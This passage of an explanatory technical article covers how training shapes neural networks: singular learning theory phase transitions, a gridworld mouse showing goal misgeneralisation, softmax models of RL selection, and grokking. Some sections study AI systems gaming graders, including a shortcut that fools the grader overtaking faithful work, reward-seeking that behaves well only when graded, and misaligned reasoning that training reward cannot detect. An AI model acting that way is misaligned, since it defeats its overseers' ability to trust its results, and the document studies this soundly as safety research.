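where each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the solution depended on how often the features were active. When they were nearly always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, but features rarely occur together, and the ReLU removes some of the interference.

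Chen, Lau and colleagues used this network to test the free energy formula in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They gave it six equally common features, with only one active at a time. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. Representing the sixth feature fixes three more parameters (the two coordinates of a column and one bias), and each adds 1/2 to λ.

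The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. They caution that below about 400 examples, the samples became hard to classify and the formula may not apply.

They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. Training stalled at solutions from the same family of polygons, and each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the hexagon has the higher posterior probability at 1,000 examples. They suggest the move might be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

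Chen and colleagues proposed that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, a switch between the same two solutions as n grows. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their calculations supported it for all but two of the transitions they saw, and were inconclusive for those two. The missing hexagon doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which allows Bayesian switches with no counterpart in training.

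In developmental interpretability, researchers apply these ideas to larger networks to find when new structure forms during training. They estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones, measuring the average rise in loss, and multiplying it by n/ln n. A sudden change in the estimate suggests that the network has reorganised, but the estimates can be inaccurate. For the most redundant solutions, Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates, which are impossible for a true λ, though the estimates still ranked the solutions in the right order.

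### A mouse that learns the corner first

The theory also extends to agents that learn from rewards. A policy is the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions, and its regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free energy formula with regret in place of loss. It holds, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. If one policy's regret is lower than another's by δG and its learning coefficient is higher by δλ, the posterior switches to it when n/ln n = δλ/δG.

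They tested the predicted order in a simulated 11 × 11 grid, where a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks by 2% with each extra step. In 40% of episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically went through three phases:

| Phase | Policy | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, ignoring the cheese | 28 |
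| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks. Regret fell quickly at each transition while λ rose, as the theory predicts. An agent whose training stopped in phase 2 would have headed for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only in part of its training.

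The results support the predicted order, but they don't show that Bayesian reasoning explains it, because saddle-to-saddle dynamics also lead from simple solutions to complex ones. The sequence can also vary. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese's position was random in 60% or 70% of episodes, every run skipped phase 2.

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examined the inside of the networks. A susceptibility measures how the λ of one part of a network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. In phase 1, most positions where moving up and left could not reach the cheese had susceptibilities near zero, but a few with the cheese next to the top-left corner stood out. Removing these few from training reduced the share of runs that reached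 phase 3 from 91% to 67%, while removing a matching set of positions near the opposite corner reduced it only to 89%. The measurements therefore helped identify data that made runs more likely to reach a later phase.

### Traces of earlier phases

In some training settings, the researchers could test whether phase 2 has a lasting effect. Of 104 runs with the same data distribution and objective, 79 passed through phase 2 and 25 skipped it, and both groups ended in phase 3.

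Their susceptibilities differed at the end of training. In runs that had visited phase 2, the network responded more distinctively to positions where the mouse started below and to the right of the cheese, which the phase 2 policy already handled well. But these runs had also reached phase 3 later, and the distinction fades during phase 3. When Elliott and colleagues compared runs 6,000 steps after each had entered phase 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though a weak correlation with time spent in phase 2 remained. They conclude that they cannot detect a trace of phase 2 separate from this difference in timing.

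Another measurement did differ between runs that went through phase 2 and runs that skipped it. The researchers took the change in the network's internal activity that moving the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse would cause, and added a multiple of it to that activity. They recorded how large the multiple had to be to change the network's preferred move. In both groups, it had to be larger when the mouse was directly to the right of the cheese or directly below it. This asymmetry was greater in runs that had skipped phase 2, both at the start of phase 3 and at the end of training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were left over from phase 2. Chance determined which runs skipped phase 2, so some other difference between the runs could have caused both the skipping and the greater asymmetry.

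The evidence for a lasting effect of the initial weights is stronger. When the cheese's position was always random, no direction was special, yet about 79% of 101 networks singled out one or two directions early in training, and the initial weights largely determined which ones. By the end of training, the susceptibilities showed special directions in only 2 of 97 networks, but the directions they had shown earlier were still harder to override. Both of these measures are internal, and the policy remained close to optimal.

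### Why persistence needs another argument

A Bayesian posterior depends on the prior and the examples, but not on the order of the examples or which solutions were favoured earlier, so it cannot be path dependent. Free energy can explain why the pentagon should come before the hexagon, but not why SGD stays at the pentagon once the hexagon has become more probable.

The formula doesn't give a timescale either. Its n is the number of examples, but SGD may go through the same examples thousands of times. In the gridworld, the researchers compared n with the number of episodes seen so far, but they acknowledge that no theory yet connects the posterior precisely to SGD.

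Slow escape offers an explanation for persistence. Picture the solution as a valley in the loss, separated from a better one by a ridge of height ΔE. Gradient flow would never cross the ridge, but the random noise in SGD occasionally might. If the noise acts like heat at temperature T, the average time to escape is

τ ≈ τ₀ e^(ΔE/T),

where τ₀ is a basic timescale. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes T to be proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When ΔE is 10 times T, the exponential factor is about 22,000. Halving the learning rate raises it to about 490 million, so a solution that is temporary early in training can become practically permanent as the learning rate falls. This may be why, in Pawlak's experiments, resetting the learning rate repaired most of the damage from blurred images.

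The same paper reports that networks took much longer to reach the best solution when they started in a poorer local minimum. The exponential formula is still an idealisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that it assumes equally strong noise in every direction.

The learning coefficient also affects escape. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) analyses gradient descent with such idealised noise when the way out leads over an ordinary saddle. At low temperatures, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor, the escape time for a network with d weights is proportional to

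T^(λ − d/2) e^(ΔE/T).

A smaller λ makes the valley larger, so the network takes longer to leave it. With two weights and T = 0.0001, reducing λ from 1 to 1/2 makes escape about 100 times slower if the ridge height is the same and the other constants are similar. Simplicity can therefore help a solution last as well as appear early. To apply the formula to a real network, researchers would have to identify the valleys and the routes between them, and check that SGD's noise behaves as assumed.

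When many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, noise can move the weights among them without any escape. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) discusses earlier proofs that SGD drifts towards flatter parts of such a set. This drift may be why the gridworld networks' λ fell during phase 3 although their policies barely changed.

### The dispute over using the theory

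Critics question whether singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning, explains much about SGD. *my impression of singular learning theory*, a LessWrong post, accepts that SGD may favour broad valleys. It argues that no clear mechanism draws SGD towards the points where several valleys meet, which is the part specific to SLT. Another post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that the theory can fail even for Bayesian learners, using the example of a network that learns modular addition, for which mean-field theory makes accurate predictions.

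Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the polygon and gridworld studies, agrees that the link between Bayesian switches and changes during training is not obvious. He argues that the same critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, govern both. The posterior concentrates around them, and gradient descent slows near them. The polygon experiments support this, because SGD and posterior sampling found the same family of solutions. The gridworld researchers also cite successful experiments based on the theory, although they accept that these don't establish the link.

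*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) connects SGD to the Bayesian posterior more directly. It models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are easier to reach than others. Hennick and De Baerdemacker find that, with reasonable training settings, if SGD settles into a local steady state, its distribution is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for which nearby solutions are accessible. Tempering makes the posterior more or less concentrated.

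Accessibility brings training history back into the theory, because the solutions a network can reach depend on where earlier training left it. But a steady state only describes where the weights settle. To predict how long a network will keep the pentagon, we would also need to know the height of the loss barrier between it and the hexagon, which cannot be calculated from their losses and learning coefficients alone.

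## Reinforcement learning as selection among existing behaviours

The mouse in the gridworld started from random weights, but language models usually start reinforcement learning (RL) with many behaviours from pretraining and fine-tuning. RL scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In toy models of this stage, the existing behaviours compete for a fixed amount of probability. Unlike the free energy formula, the equations of these models include the starting point, so they can show when an early advantage grows, lasts or disappears.

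### How reward moves probabilities

Suppose a model chooses among a fixed list of actions. Each action i has an adjustable number θᵢ, its logit, and the model chooses it with probability

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / (e^(θ₁) + e^(θ₂) + …).

This is a softmax policy. If action i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is J = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + …, and training adjusts the policy to increase J.

Increasing θᵢ by a small amount ε raises πᵢ by επᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other probability πⱼ by επᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives επᵢ(rᵢ − J). Gradient flow, which here runs uphill, therefore moves each logit at the rate

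dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

The difference rᵢ − J is the action's advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the policy's current average reward. The factor πᵢ appears because the policy learns only from the actions it takes, so a common action receives more updates than a rare one.

Now let actions 1 and 2 earn the same reward, while a third earns less. Actions 1 and 2 have the same advantage, so whichever is more likely has the faster-growing logit, and the ratio between their probabilities widens. Dividing each equation by e^(θᵢ) shows how far this goes. Since πᵢ/e^(θᵢ) is the same for every action, e^(−θ₁) and e^(−θ₂) fall at the same rate, and

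e^(−θ₁) − e^(−θ₂)

never changes. The product example had a conserved quantity too, u² − v², which preserved an imbalance between two layers. Here conservation makes an imbalance grow.

### Two equally good actions

For example, suppose three actions have starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If each logit starts at the logarithm of its action's probability, e^(−θ₁) starts at 10 and e^(−θ₂) at 20. Both must fall by the same amount. As the first approaches 0, the second approaches 10, so θ₁ can rise without limit but θ₂ can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The first action's share of the successes therefore tends to 1.

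| Success rate | Time | First action's share of successes | Second action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 6 | 76% | 12% |
| 90% | 13 | 88% | 11% |
| 99% | 64 | 96% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 530 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

The second action's probability rises at first, because the action is better than failing, and peaks at about 13%. It then falls as the first action, which is no better, becomes more likely. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, the success rate would follow exactly the same curve, but the second action would end up more likely. The learned behaviour is therefore path-dependent even when the data and rewards are fixed.

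The takeover is slow, however, because both actions' advantages equal the failure rate, so the updates that separate them shrink as the policy improves. In the long run, the ratio of their probabilities grows only as the square root of time. If training stops at 90% success, the second action still accounts for about one in eight successes.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved the result for any number of options. Options with less than the highest reward eventually vanish, and among those that share the highest reward, any initial difference in probability keeps growing. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published a shorter proof of the second part in July 2026, along with three toy models built on the same equation.

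### Penalties that preserve or erase the start

Developers often add a term to the objective that penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual penalty is β times the sum of πᵢ ln(πᵢ/π⁰ᵢ) over all actions, where π⁰ᵢ is the starting probability and β sets the strength. The best policy under this objective has

πᵢ proportional to π⁰ᵢ e^(rᵢ/β).

Two actions with equal rewards have their starting probabilities multiplied by the same number, so the optimum keeps their original ratio.

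Another common addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions. With a bonus of strength β, the best policy has πᵢ proportional to e^(rᵢ/β). This does not depend on the starting probabilities, so equally rewarded actions end up equally likely. The table applies both changes to the worked example, with β = 0.2.

| Objective | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Initial 2 to 1 ratio |
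|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 100% | 0% | 0% | Amplified |
| Penalty for leaving the start | 64% | 32% | 4% | Preserved |
| Entropy bonus | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% | Erased |

This small model can therefore produce all three outcomes for early structure, depending on a term that developers may add for unrelated reasons. The figures describe only the optimum. The penalty has zero gradient at the starting policy, so the ratio begins to widen just as it would without a penalty, and only later returns to 2 to 1. If a run ends early, the ratio could still be too high.

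Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the amplifying case as a practical problem. A chemist who wants many promising molecules, for instance, has little use for a policy that proposes the same one every time. From the softmax equation they showed that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

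πᵢaᵢ − πⱼaⱼ,

where a is the advantage. They conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is built into the goal of maximising average reward and is not a symptom of poor exploration.

They claim more than their theorem proves. They say the ratio grows exponentially, even between outcomes with equal rewards, but this requires the difference πᵢaᵢ − πⱼaⱼ to stay well above zero. In the worked example, that difference shrinks along with the failure rate. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would not change. They also say collapse is inevitable regardless of any entropy bonus, but a bonus changes the objective and therefore the optimum.

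Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor πᵢ in the update. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to the outcomes' rewards, so in the worked example it splits its probability equally between the two successful actions. To apply this to real training, they modified GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They estimated each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group.

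They tested the method on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. In two dimensions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered them all and came about nine times closer to the target distribution. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, with a distance of 0.00052 for ordinary GRPO and 0.00037 for the modified version. Ordinary GRPO collapsed despite having an entropy bonus. This is consistent with the table, because the bonus barely changes a logit when the action is rare. An outcome that the policy has almost stopped producing therefore recovers very slowly and may not recover before training ends.

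### A shortcut that pays better

In another of Geodesic's toy models, the actions have different rewards. The model can attempt its tasks faithfully, which succeeds 80% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.8, since failing earns 0. It can also use a shortcut that fools the grader every time and earns 1.

The faithful action can stay ahead for a while if it starts with a higher probability. In the worked example, it starts at 0.10 and the shortcut at 0.05, which makes the average reward 0.13. The faithful logit then rises at 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.067 and the shortcut's at 0.05 × 0.87 = 0.044. The faithful action's logit rises faster despite its lower reward because it is tried twice as often. If both actions start at 0.05, the shortcut leads from the beginning.

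The faithful action's lead is temporary. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8, so the faithful action's advantage approaches zero while the shortcut keeps an advantage of about 0.2. In Geodesic's simulations, policies that first learned the faithful solution shifted towards the shortcut when training continued. Barzdukas and colleagues' proof implies that under gradient flow this shift must eventually happen, however rare the shortcut is at first.

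The shortcut may take a very long time to take over. When only the two actions remain, it takes about 270 units of time to grow from 1% to 50%, and about 2,530 to grow from 0.1% to 50%. In the worked example, the policy went from 15% to 90% success in 13 units. Making a shortcut ten times rarer before RL therefore delays its takeover roughly tenfold, and many runs would end before then.

That figure depends heavily on the update rule. The natural policy gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the policy rather than the logits, drops the factor πᵢ and moves each logit at a rate equal to its advantage. The odds of the shortcut then grow exponentially. The shortcut takes only 23 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, and 35 to rise from 0.1%, so making it ten times rarer adds only 12 units. Equally rewarded actions also keep their starting ratio under this rule. Geodesic notes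 that its results rely on the softmax parameterisation and lists other choices as an open question. A language model adjusts shared weights rather than one logit per behaviour, so neither rule describes it exactly.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can permanently prevent the shortcut from becoming more likely than the faithful action. At the optimum, the odds of the shortcut against the faithful action are the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.2/β). If the faithful action starts out 100 times as likely, a strong penalty (β = 0.2) gives a factor of 2.7, and the faithful action remains about 37 times as likely. A weaker penalty (β = 0.02) gives a factor of about 22,000, and the shortcut ends up about 220 times as likely as the faithful action. Keeping the faithful action more likely therefore requires both a favourable start and a strong penalty.

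### Chance in the early steps

Gradient flow averages over every action the policy might take. Real training samples only a few answers, and an action that isn't among them receives no credit. In the worked example, 52% of groups of four attempts contain no success. Every attempt in such a group receives the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. When a success does occur, it is the second action one time in three, and training then makes that action more likely to be sampled again.

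Geodesic simulated this with groups of sampled actions, starting from policies in which the two best actions were equally likely. Gradient flow would have kept them equal, but the sampled runs diverged, and many ended up strongly favouring one action or the other. Larger groups and a lower learning rate reduced this divergence. In the model with the shortcut, some starting points from which gradient flow avoids the shortcut still led to it in a fraction of the runs, because the policy happened to sample it early.

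Sampling also creates a threshold that the smooth equation lacks. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied language-model agents that had to abandon a familiar action after it failed and switch to a new one. The agents learned the new action, and applied it under other rules as well, when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with it was above a certain level. Otherwise, they stuck with the familiar action.

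If an attempt succeeds with the new action one time in a thousand, about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain such a success. A run with 100 groups would contain fewer than one such group on average, and a run with 10,000 would contain about 80. Under gradient flow, a probability of 0.001 would always be enough eventually. The threshold depends on the experiments' settings. A formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the result for a recipe that lay between the others, but not for lower learning rates or new model sizes.

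In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a chat model with two billion parameters 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and the runs diverged. Each step used only four groups of answers, and the model scored its own answers from 0 to 9. Before training, the model always identified itself correctly. Afterwards, the identity it gave varied between runs, and in some runs it claimed to have feelings, while in others it produced streams of hyphenated words. Half the runs used a different wording when asking for the score, but runs with the same wording also diverged. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and it isn't a clean test of path dependence, because the model's scoring changed as it trained, so small early differences could alter the objective itself.

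### Selecting a whole policy

An action in these models can stand for a complete policy. Barzdukas and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of such policies, each with its own way of responding to every kind of prompt. The mixture's weights follow the softmax equation, with each policy's reward averaged over the training tasks. RL then changes how often the language model uses each policy, but not the policies themselves. A policy that does well on the training tasks becomes dominant, so the language model also adopts that policy's behaviour on other tasks.

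They built such a mixture from Gemma 3 1B, a small open language model. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were the same under both labels. They fine-tuned the model on 1,500 sample answers from two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, which identified the active policy. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

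They then trained it with RL on label A alone, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. Averaged over five runs, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B selected Bob instead. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had lost no knowledge, but it had stopped using the policy that would have answered them correctly under the other label.

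The result doesn't depend on the names or the model's size, since it recurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version where the two policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. With six labels, a model trained on any three learned to refuse questions under the other three. In another mixture, the tasks carried dates from 2024 to 2027. Training on tasks dated 2025 improved performance for that year but left it poor for 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. Regularly retraining a model on recent tasks would not remove this kind of failure, because each round would fix only the period it covered.

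These experiments confirm that training selects the policy with the highest reward. They provide less evidence about amplification among policies with equal rewards, since Alice earned rewards under label A and Bob earned none. The mixture was also artificial, because the researchers wrote the policies and used labels that made the tasks trivial to tell apart. Barzdukas and colleagues present it as proof that such failures can exist and as a test bed for detecting them, not as a description of how ordinary models fail.

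In Geodesic's remaining toy model, the options are now patterns of reasoning. An aligned pattern and a misaligned one both complete the training tasks, while a third usually fails. The first two earn equal rewards because the reward depends only on the result, but only the aligned pattern leads to good behaviour in new situations.

In the worked example, suppose that the aligned pattern starts with a probability of 0.10 and the misaligned one with 0.05, and that both always succeed in training. When the success rate reaches 99%, the aligned pattern has a probability of about 95%. If the starting values are swapped, it ends at about 4%, but the training curve is identical, so measuring reward during training could not distinguish the two models. In new situations where the misaligned pattern always fails, the first model would succeed about 95% of the time and the second about 4%. *Understanding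 Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows that history also matters when an agent learns several tasks in turn.

### How reward-seeking could spread

Some patterns of reasoning may earn more reward because they work on many tasks. Reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about how an answer will be graded and then acting to score well, may be one of them. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as its grader rewards good behaviour, but there is no guarantee that it will do so elsewhere. RL doesn't have to produce this habit, because a model could learn which actions score well on each task without reasoning about how it will be graded.

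*Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes when one or the other should win. On each task, the model either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill, meaning a method specific to that task. Three sets of quantities decide the outcome:

- The skill gap is the difference between how well the model performs with reward-seeking and how well it performs without it.
- Learnability is how quickly each of the two approaches improves with practice. An approach gets more practice the more often the model uses it.
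- Transfer is how much progress on one task carries over to others. The habit of reward-seeking, skill at reward-seeking and the local skills can each transfer to a different degree.

With a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It may perform better from the start and take over before the local skill catches up, or it may start level and improve faster. If the local skill improves quickly enough, it catches up while the model still seldom thinks about reward, and after that nothing favours thinking about reward. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, so which one dominates depends on which got ahead soon enough. The early balance between skills therefore has a lasting effect on how the model reasons, but not on its final reward.

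Training on more tasks favours skills that transfer between them. Suppose progress on each task produces a fraction c as much progress on each of the others, and these contributions add up. With N similar tasks, progress on each one is then 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast as it would be alone. For 100 tasks, a skill with c = 0.1 improves 10.9 times as fast, and one with c = 0.01 only about twice as fast. If reward-seeking transfers well and the local methods do not, adding tasks helps reward-seeking far more.

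This leads to the post's main prediction, that the rarer reward-seeking is before RL, the more varied the tasks must be for it to take over. The boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the initial frequency of reward-seeking multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor. The pattern held in simulations where tasks differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

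The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and the post measures neither. The post also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about reward, an assumption it calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the toy model includes no penalty for maintaining skills, although a separate reward-seeking skill might not be worth maintaining if it relied on the local skills anyway. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers across many tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general abilities of every kind, and the equations can't be used to predict which of them a model will acquire.

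Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure these pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published it in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several RL pipelines, which moves the discussion from plausible explanations towards quantities that others can check.

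Such pressures need measuring because reinforcement learning can spread any trait that occurs alongside reward, even one that does not help earn it. Suppose a trait appears in a fraction q of a model's answers, and answers with the trait earn d more reward on average than answers without it. Under the natural policy gradient, q changes at the rate q(1 − q)d. If 20% of answers have the trait, and they succeed 60% of the time against 50% for the rest, q initially rises at 0.016 per unit of time. A verbal habit that happens to accompany good solutions would therefore spread just as fast as the reasoning that produced them.

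Some direct evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during RL. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, without safety training. The researchers used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL.

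The two results needn't conflict, since the models differ in size and in how they were trained. Toy models suggest that the outcome depends on the skill gap and the set of tasks, but nobody has measured these in either study's model, so almost any result would fit. Neither study varied the range of tasks, so neither tests the prediction about diversity.

### Predicting real training runs

Existing training runs have turned out to be easier to analyse than *Physics of RL* suggested, at least for simple predictions. That paper called analysing them "hopelessly difficult" and recommended small, purpose-built experiments instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator-type equation, which biologists use to describe how a variant spreads through a population. The equation combines how common a behaviour is before RL with its selective advantage, measured as the number of standard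 deviations by which its reward exceeds that of the alternatives in the same group of answers.

The equation has one constant, which reflects how fast a given training recipe learns. Beam's developers fitted this constant on a single run and then predicted the increase in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual increases and were better than predictions based only on the starting model's best results in several attempts. With the same constant and measurements taken before the first training step, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

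This is the best evidence that selection among existing behaviours describes something important about large-scale training. But a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained, and the constant is specific to one recipe. The predictions also concern behaviours with different rewards, so they don't show whether the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours gains on the other, which is where the softmax gradient and the natural gradient differ.

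Another test is whether RL lets a model do anything it couldn't do before. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that 100 steps of RL on reasoning problems made models more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts, but did not increase the share of problems they could solve in many attempts, which is what selection would produce. Probability also moved towards correct answers. This counts against the competing explanation that RL merely sharpens the model, making its most common answers more common whether they are right or wrong. When the researchers adjusted the randomness of the models' sampling to remove any effect of sharpening, at least 97% of the improvement remained from step 20 onwards.

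Selection is still an incomplete description. The agents in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* applied a rare action to rules beyond those where it had first succeeded. A model with a fixed list of independent actions cannot represent this. The runs were also short, at a hundred steps. Over longer training, rewarded behaviours can combine into new ones, which changes the set of behaviours to select from.

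### What counts as one behaviour

Every model of this kind begins by dividing what a network does into categories. The division is obvious for multiple-choice answers, and Barzdukas and colleagues made it obvious for policies by attaching names to them. Motivations are much harder to divide, because several can produce the same answer together. Geodesic suggests that a network may act on a weighted combination of drives, in which case an action has no single reason, and a reward strengthens each drive according to how much it contributed.

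Inoculation prompting is a training method that tries to control which motivation RL reinforces. Developers tell a model that shortcuts are acceptable, so that when it takes one, RL reinforces following instructions rather than a desire for reward. Puria (2026) argues in *Puria's Shortform* that nobody can yet predict whether RL will reinforce the intended motivation. Training might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to some other feature of the training tasks.

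Puria gives the example of removing general knowledge about automated graders from a model's training data to try to make it less concerned with scores. A model that follows graders' instructions to the letter may currently do so only on tasks where it recognises an automated grader. If it could no longer recognise one, the habit would still earn rewards, but the model might extend it to work that humans judge. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. In the softmax model, the two possibilities correspond to different ways of grouping the same answers into actions, and the equation applies to both.

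## Small trained networks in which one solution replaces another

Researchers can more easily tell which solution a network is using when they have designed its task to have two known solutions. Some small networks trained on such tasks memorised sums before learning to compute them. Others learned from their prompts and later stopped doing so, and others still kept pursuing an old goal after training on a new one. No equations describe these networks exactly. Researchers study them by examining their internal parts, or by changing the data or the weights and training again.

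### From memorising sums to computing them

In grokking, a network fits its training data but does badly on new examples, then abruptly does well on them after much more training on the same data. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

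The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. It represents a number a by the values cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k is a frequency. Its attention and hidden neurons combine the values for two numbers, a and b, into the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). Each possible answer c then receives a score, or logit, built from terms of the form

cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

This equals 1 at the correct answer, but one frequency barely separates that answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.40.

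Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on this circuit. Keeping only the five frequencies in its output reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activity that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for giving every answer the same probability.

They then looked for the same frequencies earlier in training. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training examples without using these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing them hurt its training performance more and more, so the circuit was forming, although the loss on new pairs had not yet improved. The sudden improvement on new pairs came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

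### Why weight decay favours one circuit

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once a network answers its training examples correctly, larger logits still reduce the loss by making the network more confident, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Shifting weight to the more efficient circuit can give both larger logits and smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, but a circuit that adds correctly does not, so the adding circuit becomes more efficient when there is enough data.

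A simple calculation shows what this trade-off implies. Let G and M be the strengths of the generalising and memorising circuits, which add up to the logit of the correct answer on training examples. If the circuits use separate weights and all the weights in a circuit grow together, the weight-decay penalty is proportional to

P_G² G^(2/κ) + P_M² M^(2/κ).

Here P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights each circuit needs for a strength of 1, and κ is roughly the number of layers. Suppose P_M is twice P_G. With κ = 1, the penalty for a given total strength is smallest when the generalising circuit is four times as strong as the memorising one. With κ = 2, it is smallest when the network uses only the generalising circuit. With κ above 2, that is still the best solution, but using only the memorising circuit is a local minimum, so a network that memorises first could get stuck there.

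Efficiency explains which circuit takes over, but grokking also requires that circuit to form more slowly than the other. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where each circuit's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, as in the uv example. The simulation reproduced grokking when they gave the generalising circuit a smaller starting value, which made it learn more slowly. When both circuits learned at the same speed, performance on new examples improved without delay. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, it never took over.

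### Reversing the change by removing data

The theory predicts that a network can lose a general solution if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on a small subset of them. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, which they call ungrokking. In the teacher-student networks, forgetting followed a switch to a new task, but here the researchers only removed data. The strength of weight decay did not affect the critical size, as the theory predicts, because it changes the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. They found the same result on most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tested.

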